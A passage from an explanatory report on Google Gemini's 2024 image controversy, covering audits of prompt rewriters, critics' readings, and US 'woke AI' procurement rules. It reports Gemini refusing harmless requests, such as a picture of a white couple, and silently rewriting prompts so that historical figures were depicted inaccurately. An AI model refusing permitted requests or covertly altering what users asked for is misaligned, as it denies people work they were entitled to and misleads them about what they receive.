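### Prompt rewriting as a cause

None of this work shows whether a stereotype in a finished picture came from the rewriter or the image model. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) separated the two by collecting the rewritten prompts as well as the pictures. They audited DALL-E 3, OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4.

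The study used 280 prompts about everyday life, such as "a living room". It tested each one in English with no country named, and in 31 other versions that named a country or region and used a language spoken there, for 8,960 prompts in all. The rewriters changed the American versions least. For many other places, they kept adding the same few words whatever the subject was. They added snow and birch trees even to Finnish prompts about politics or advertising, and pyramids and sphinxes to Egyptian ones. For the Swiss and Nordic versions, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of the rewritten prompts.

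To test whether these words changed the pictures, the team gave both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten ones to two open image models that have no rewriter. Everything else stayed the same, so any consistent difference had to come from the rewriting. Both models produced more stereotyped pictures from the rewritten prompts. Only after rewriting, kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones became distinctive of the United Kingdom. India was a partial exception because the models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, though rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

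The main causal test used only OpenAI's rewritten prompts and covered only the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, with a smaller follow-up on Switzerland. For Imagen 4, the more a rewritten prompt differed from the version that named no country, the more the image differed too. This correlation was stronger (0.50) than for DALL-E 3 (0.27) or GPT-Image (0.28), but it does not establish that Google's rewriter caused the stereotypes.

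This audit found national stereotypes, and the prompt rewriters made the pictures less varied, whereas Gemini's pictures were too varied. But the same mechanism could produce both snow in a Finnish advertisement and a Black soldier in a Nazi uniform. A rewriter adds the same material to prompts on unrelated subjects, and the image model draws it.

In March 2026, Urman and colleagues obtained Imagen 4's rewritten prompts through Google's developer interface, so Google was by then rewriting prompts for at least one of its image models. This makes reports that the Gemini app did so two years earlier easier to believe, but doesn't prove them. Imagen 4 returned a picture for all 8,960 prompts, while the two OpenAI models refused some even after repeated attempts. However, none of the prompts asked for people of a named race, which was the kind of request Gemini had refused.

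### Audits of Google's later models

If Google had simply kept its 2024 approach, its later models ought to show varied people by default. Two audits found the reverse.

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone". Each model produced 400 pictures per prompt, for a total of 3,200. A face classifier labelled 96.4% of them white. The share was 95.9% for Google's model, whose 1,600 pictures included no Black or Asian people, and 96.9% for OpenAI's. The models differed far more on gender, with 94% of Google's people looking like women and 71% of OpenAI's looking like men.

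The racial labels may overstate how uniform the faces were. Balestri also measured skin tone on the ten-point Monk scale, where the averages for Google's model ran from about 4 to 5 depending on the prompt, against about 3.5 for OpenAI's. Google's mid-scale averages are somewhat inconsistent with labelling nearly all the faces "white". Blusher and warm make-up on the many women in Google's pictures may partly explain the mismatch, because they darken the measured tone. Even if the classifier mislabelled a fair number of faces, the default output still had very little variety.

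In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared generated pictures with American census figures. They gave Imagen 4 Fast and two models from other companies 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, and generated 100 pictures per prompt with each model. For occupations, Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people by 20%. Only 172 of its roughly 15,000 pictures showed someone whom the classifier labelled Black, although the team had deliberately included places and surnames with large Black populations, such as Baltimore. Whenever the census share of Black people was above 5%, the share in the model's pictures was lower.

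Overall, Stable Diffusion 3.5 was further from the census than Imagen 4 Fast. The team measured the distance as the share of pictures that would have to change category to match the census. It was 31% for Imagen 4 Fast and for FLUX Schnell, and 45% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which drew far more Asian people than the census would suggest. Mucher and colleagues say they were trying out a method, not fully assessing any model. They also used another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label race. It tended to label as Hispanic some faces that human reviewers saw as white, so the true excess of white faces may be larger than reported.

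Google may have overcorrected after the controversy, but these audits can't establish that. In 2024 people were using Imagen 2 inside a chatbot, with whatever instructions Google had placed between the user and the image model. The audits tested different models through developer interfaces, which may lack the app's instructions. The prompts were also different, and nobody ran the same ones on the Gemini app before and after the pause. Google's own measurements show that Imagen 2 already produced mostly light-skinned people when tested by itself, so this default is not new. OpenAI's model also produced a slightly higher share of white people by default than Google's, which suggests a cause common to both companies, such as their training data. A better test of overcorrection would run the same neutral prompts on successive versions of the Gemini app.

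The audits also lag behind Google's current image models. These are now called Nano Banana, a name that began with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Google announced in *Nano Banana 2* that the new model would replace Nano Banana Pro as the standard model in the Gemini app. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 image generators, including Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro. Some of the prompts named no race, as a test of defaults requires, but the paper reports how attractive the resulting faces were and not which races appeared.

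Other prompts in the audit asked for a white person in a particular occupation, such as doctor, lawyer or nurse. Alvero and colleagues don't report how often the models refused, but they do report scores for white faces that both Google models produced, so neither model can have had a general block on requests for white people.

None of these audits gave a Google model a historical prompt, and there appears to be no published test of Google's current image models on such prompts. Google says Nano Banana 2 can use image search while generating images, which resembles the retrieval that helped DALL-E 3 in DoFaiR. Researchers could test whether this helps with popes and Founding Fathers by running DoFaiR's cases through the Gemini app, which can generate people again.

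## How critics and governments interpreted the episode

Google and most of its critics agreed that Gemini's pictures of popes and German soldiers were wrong, but they disagreed about why the company had released a system that produced them. Most of those who accused Gemini of bias against white people were conservatives, while people with a range of political views criticized Google's competence.

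### The charge of anti-white bias

The story became partisan within days. Platformer noted that the conservative New York Post put it on its cover under the words "History messin'", and that House Republicans reposted the cover with the caption "Joe Biden's America". In *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), published in The New York Times, the conservative columnist Ross Douthat argued that "woke A.I." was a technical description, not an insult. He cited Gemini's refusals to show white people and a journalist's finding that it would argue for being child-free but not for having a large family.

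Douthat's claim is fairly easy to test because it concerns Gemini's output, not the intentions of anyone at Google. A tester can change one word in a request and compare the results. Gemini drew a Chinese couple but refused to draw a white one, so it treated the groups unequally on that request.

Other critics blamed the slant on Google's culture. For *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, published by the online outlet The Free Press, Block and Reingold (2024) interviewed former Google employees, who said the culture put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of good products. They said that Google had discouraged them from hiring white men, and that engineers had to list the "DEI impact" of even tiny software fixes. One former AI researcher, who asked for anonymity, called the model "just a reflection of the people who trained it".

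The best-known of them was Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital who had worked at Google's investment arm, Google Ventures, from 2016 to 2019. He said that about 20 of Google Ventures' 80 employees had threatened to quit unless it hired at least two more women as general partners, and that the chief executive gave in and appointed someone unqualified. Google Ventures called his claims "baseless and factually inaccurate" and said it hired and promoted only on merit. Maguire had a personal stake in the matter, since the firm had promised him a general partner's job. David Kiferbaum, a business manager who left Google in 2023, described pressure to recruit minority candidates.

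These accounts would explain Gemini's images only if they connected Google's culture to a decision about the product. Maguire left more than four years before the launch, and neither he nor Kiferbaum describes working on the image feature. If their accounts are true, they help to explain why Google's staff might have worried more about pictures showing only white people than about pictures leaving them out. But OpenAI had adopted a similar rule in 2022, so Google could have wanted one without having an unusual culture. The warning that Pirate Wires reported would be stronger evidence of a deliberate choice, but it would show only that Google tolerated a known fault, not that it wanted false pictures of history.

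Lack of intent doesn't excuse the refusals, however. If a bank's software turned down applicants of one race, the bank could not answer their complaint by showing that nobody had planned it. People who asked Gemini for a picture of a white couple and were refused had the same kind of complaint, although much less was at stake.

### Leadership, fear and faulty guardrails

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology and business newsletter Stratechery and says he normally avoids politics, first accused Google of timidity. He charitably assumed that it had distorted the pictures because it feared accusations of bias. He changed his mind after seeing Gemini's text answers, which seemed to him to share a consistent political viewpoint. Nate Silver had compared that viewpoint to that of the median member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Thompson thought a timid company would not express such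 opinions openly.

Thompson compared Google with Microsoft, whose employees celebrated the completion of Windows Phone 7 by parading mock hearses for the iPhone and the BlackBerry. He argued that years of dominance had turned Microsoft's goal of putting its software on every computer into an unquestioned assumption, and that Google's dominance in search had similarly let its staff believe they had a duty to tell users what to think. He wanted Google to remove employees who used the company to pursue a political programme, along with the managers who had allowed them to, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai".

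Thompson probably abandoned timidity as an explanation too soon. A company that fears accusations of racism much more than accusations of wokeness will take more care to avoid the former, and the results may look politically motivated even if nobody has a political agenda. Thompson's call to remove employees who used Gemini for political ends goes beyond the evidence, because he doesn't identify any such employee and Sergey Brin said that Google did not know why its text model leaned left.

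His criticism of Google's leadership needs less proof. He quotes Silver's argument that drawing groups such as Vikings or ice hockey players is "the base case, not an edge case". Whether the cause was ideology, fear or haste, it is fair to ask how a company worth $1.8 trillion approved a product with such a predictable failure.

Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, took nearly the opposite view. He wrote that the affair "isn't really about bias" and blamed technical errors in the guardrails around Google's models. His understanding was that nobody at Google had set out to depict the pope as a woman, and that a rushed attempt to reduce bias had gone wrong. He gives no source for this, but it fits the experiment by Wan and colleagues, in which a plain diversity instruction made DALL-E 3's historical pictures less accurate.

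A technical error can also be a form of bias. Someone has to decide which requests a guardrail should treat as harmful, and Gemini's guardrails treated some requests for images of white people as harmful. Pichai had admitted to bias in his own memo.

### Criticism from AI ethics and the left

Some commentators blamed the field of AI ethics. Margaret Mitchell, the former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, replied in Time that Google had failed to apply the field's lessons. She recommended that developers work out before a launch how people will use and misuse a system, and design for each of those uses. Gemini would have needed a way to judge whether a user wanted a historical scene or a varied one, and whether a request was ambiguous or malicious. She wrote that Google seemed to have chosen a "one size fits all" approach.

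Mitchell gives Google credit for foreseeing that its model would show too many white people. She says she is guessing, but she suspects the company anticipated this problem because it was an obvious public relations risk, while the people skilled at foreseeing other uses had too little power. She has a personal interest in this diagnosis, since Google fired her and she presents herself as unusually qualified to help. Still, her main point, that people were always going to ask for popes and Vikings, is hard to dispute and close to Silver's.

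In *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, Phan, who studies race and gender in technology at Monash University in Australia, objects mainly to the backlash. She argues that companies rely on "brittle" fixes such as prompt rewriting because retraining a model is often impractical, and she thinks Gemini probably used such a fix. In her view, commentators preferred a "woke conspiracy" to this duller explanation because the conspiracy confirmed a fear that other races were replacing white people. She calls this "paranoid whiteness", and complains that the treatment of marginalised workers in AI companies got less attention than imagined erasures in generated pictures.

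Phan is right that the pictures alone don't show a plot. But she makes a claim about the motives of many commentators and supports it with only a few examples, chiefly Elon Musk and James Damore, an engineer Google fired in 2017 after he wrote a memo against its diversity policies. Her claim also fits the refusals badly, because people who complained about them were describing a real fault. Google admitted that Gemini had wrongly declined harmless requests.

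Some news coverage focused on the offence to people of colour, whom Gemini had depicted in Nazi uniform. This objection doesn't depend on Google's motives, because the Nazi state persecuted people on racial grounds, and showing its army as multiracial misrepresents both the perpetrators and their victims.

### What the pictures should have shown

Critics who agreed that Gemini had failed could still disagree about what it should depict. Dave Willner, formerly of OpenAI, told Platformer that image generators need to depict both history "with all of its warts" and a present in which not every chief executive is a white man. Those are two separate goals. Others in the debate were to represent different groups equally and to produce whatever the user wants.

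Different standards of representation would produce different results for a request for four pictures of a software developer. According to Bianchi and colleagues' figures, slightly more than half of American software developers are white, so a proportional set would contain about two white people. A set that represented four racial groups equally would contain one. Worldwide proportions would give another answer. Historical accuracy doesn't determine which standard to use, because the prompt refers to no particular time or person.

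Casey Newton, who wrote the Platformer article, leaned towards giving users what they want. He wanted companies to loosen their guardrails, be open about the biases in their models and eventually let chatbots learn each user's preferences. He conceded that this would be "for better and for worse". For example, a user who expects every doctor to be a white man would presumably keep seeing white male doctors.

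Raghavan wrote that Google's tuning had overlooked cases that should "clearly not show a range". In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) doubt that such a clear class exists, even for historical subjects. They cite the widely acclaimed Broadway musical *Hamilton*, in which people of colour play the Founding Fathers, and argue that if audiences welcome that casting, racially inaccurate pictures of historical figures are not always a problem.

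The comparison with *Hamilton* shows that the subject of a picture isn't enough to decide what Gemini should draw. A user designing a poster for a school production of the musical should be able to get a Black George Washington. But the comparison doesn't justify the pictures Gemini produced. A theatre audience knows that the casting is deliberate, whereas a person who typed "a Founding Father" had not asked for a reinterpretation and might have taken the result as a record of how the founders looked. Raghavan's "clearly" is reasonable for a request without context, but the user's stated purpose can change what Gemini should draw.

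Shaw and colleagues also tested an alternative. They asked 29 people to build collages of ten images about a human subject, using four interfaces:

- The baseline drew whatever the user typed.
- A "diverse" version, which imitated reports of how Gemini worked, had a language model rewrite the prompt to specify each person's descent and gender.
- A third version suggested more detailed prompts.
- The "agonistic" version searched Wikipedia for disputes about the subject, offered competing interpretations with reasons, and drew nothing until the user chose one.

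Participants said that 21% of the images they added with the agonistic version had expanded their original idea, compared with 7% for the diverse version and 3% for the baseline. They cited diversity as a reason for adding an image 48% of the time with the agonistic version and 28% with the diverse one. They tended to reject the silent rewriting as inaccurate and inauthentic.

This suggests that people accept varied pictures more readily when they can see the reasons and make the choice themselves. But it was a small laboratory study of an interface the researchers designed, and it measured reflection, not whether people got the picture they needed. Many users who want a quick illustration would find it tiresome to read about Wikipedia's controversies.

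### Letters from Congress and a dispute in India

On 2 March 2024 the House Judiciary Committee (2024) announced that its Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, had demanded documents from Alphabet about how it created, trained and deployed Gemini. Jordan treated Gemini as part of the committee's investigation into whether the executive branch had coerced or colluded with technology companies to censor Americans. In his letter he also asked for interviews with Gemini's senior director of product and the director of Google's Responsible Innovation team, according to the conservative outlet NewsBusters, in *Jordan Tells Google Parent Co. to Provide Info* (2024).

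To support his theory, Jordan would need evidence that contact between officials and Google affected the product. The committee's announcement cited "recent reporting" that the White House "may have influenced" Gemini. That was a reason to ask for documents, but it did not establish that the influence occurred. Google also had commercial reasons to vary the pictures.

Three Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and JD Vance, wrote to Pichai on 3 June 2024. *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024), an announcement from Lummis's office, accuses Gemini of producing outputs that "intentionally disregard" historical facts to fit "woke ideology". This accusation assumes intent, which the pictures cannot establish. The senators asked how Google had developed the model and what it was doing to prevent political bias.

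The Indian government objected to a critical text answer that Gemini gave in February 2024 to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, wrote on X that the answer broke India's internet rules and criminal law. On 1 March his ministry advised platforms to get government permission before releasing under-tested AI models, but it dropped that requirement two weeks later. Commentators linked the advisory to Gemini, though it addressed AI platforms in general.

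### The executive order on "woke AI"

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The Federal Register text, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), says that "one major AI model" had given Vikings, American founders and popes the wrong race or sex in its pictures, and that "another AI model" refused to celebrate white people's achievements. It names no model or company, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects the examples to Gemini and to Imagine, an image tool from Meta. Gemini is almost certainly the model in the first example, though this is an inference from how closely the description matches the pictures of February 2024.

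The order also attributes the problem to training, stating that the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". The available evidence does not establish this. Google admitted only to an oversight in its tuning, and the problem may have come from the rewriting of users' prompts rather than from the image model's training.

The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". It doesn't regulate what companies offer to the public. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritise "historical accuracy". The "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order gives DEI as an example of an ideological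 dogma.

The two principles can give different results when applied to Gemini. Publishing the diversity instruction might satisfy the neutrality principle, because users could see the judgment behind the pictures, but a picture of an Asian soldier in the German army of 1943 would still be inaccurate. The neutrality principle would not forbid a departure from history that the user requested, such as a *Hamilton* cast.

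The order opens by discussing images, but it defines a large language model as one that produces "natural-language responses", which excludes an image model such as Imagen 2. The definition would still cover the chat model through which people use Imagen 2, and a language model that rewrites prompts.

### The procurement rules and their status in late 2026

Russell Vought, the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, issued the detailed rules on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline, in a memorandum to agencies titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It does not mention Gemini or the altered historical figures. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends it. For image generators, agencies need to use the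 guidance to shape their documentation requirements only "where practicable".

At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. It may also ask for the system's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of bias tests, including paired-prompt tests. These optional items are the ones that would have helped with Gemini, since the standing instructions might have revealed a diversity rule and paired prompts would have exposed the refusals. A model card might have revealed neither, judging by Google's recent ones. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum in the online publication Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

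Agencies then had to turn the principles into contract terms. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on applying them to its purchases. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts, had more difficulty. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares its March and June drafts. By August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections to the proposal, including its "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final text, described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), is much softer.

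| Version | What the contractor must do | Treatment of ideology |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance with the principles | Bars manipulation in favour of ideological dogma, with DEI as an example |
| June 2026 draft | "Ensure" compliance | Bars the same manipulation but no longer mentions DEI |
| Final clause | Use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective | Mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding ideological judgments |

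The final clause uses the term "accuracy", where the executive order had used "historical accuracy". The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any change that makes outputs materially more biased. If the government ends a contract for cause, the clause limits the contractor's share of decommissioning costs to 25% of the affected order.

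The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a change to its own purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule of government-wide contracts on 6 November and start formal rulemaking later. The executive order and Vought's memorandum still bind agencies when they buy language models, despite the clause's softer wording.
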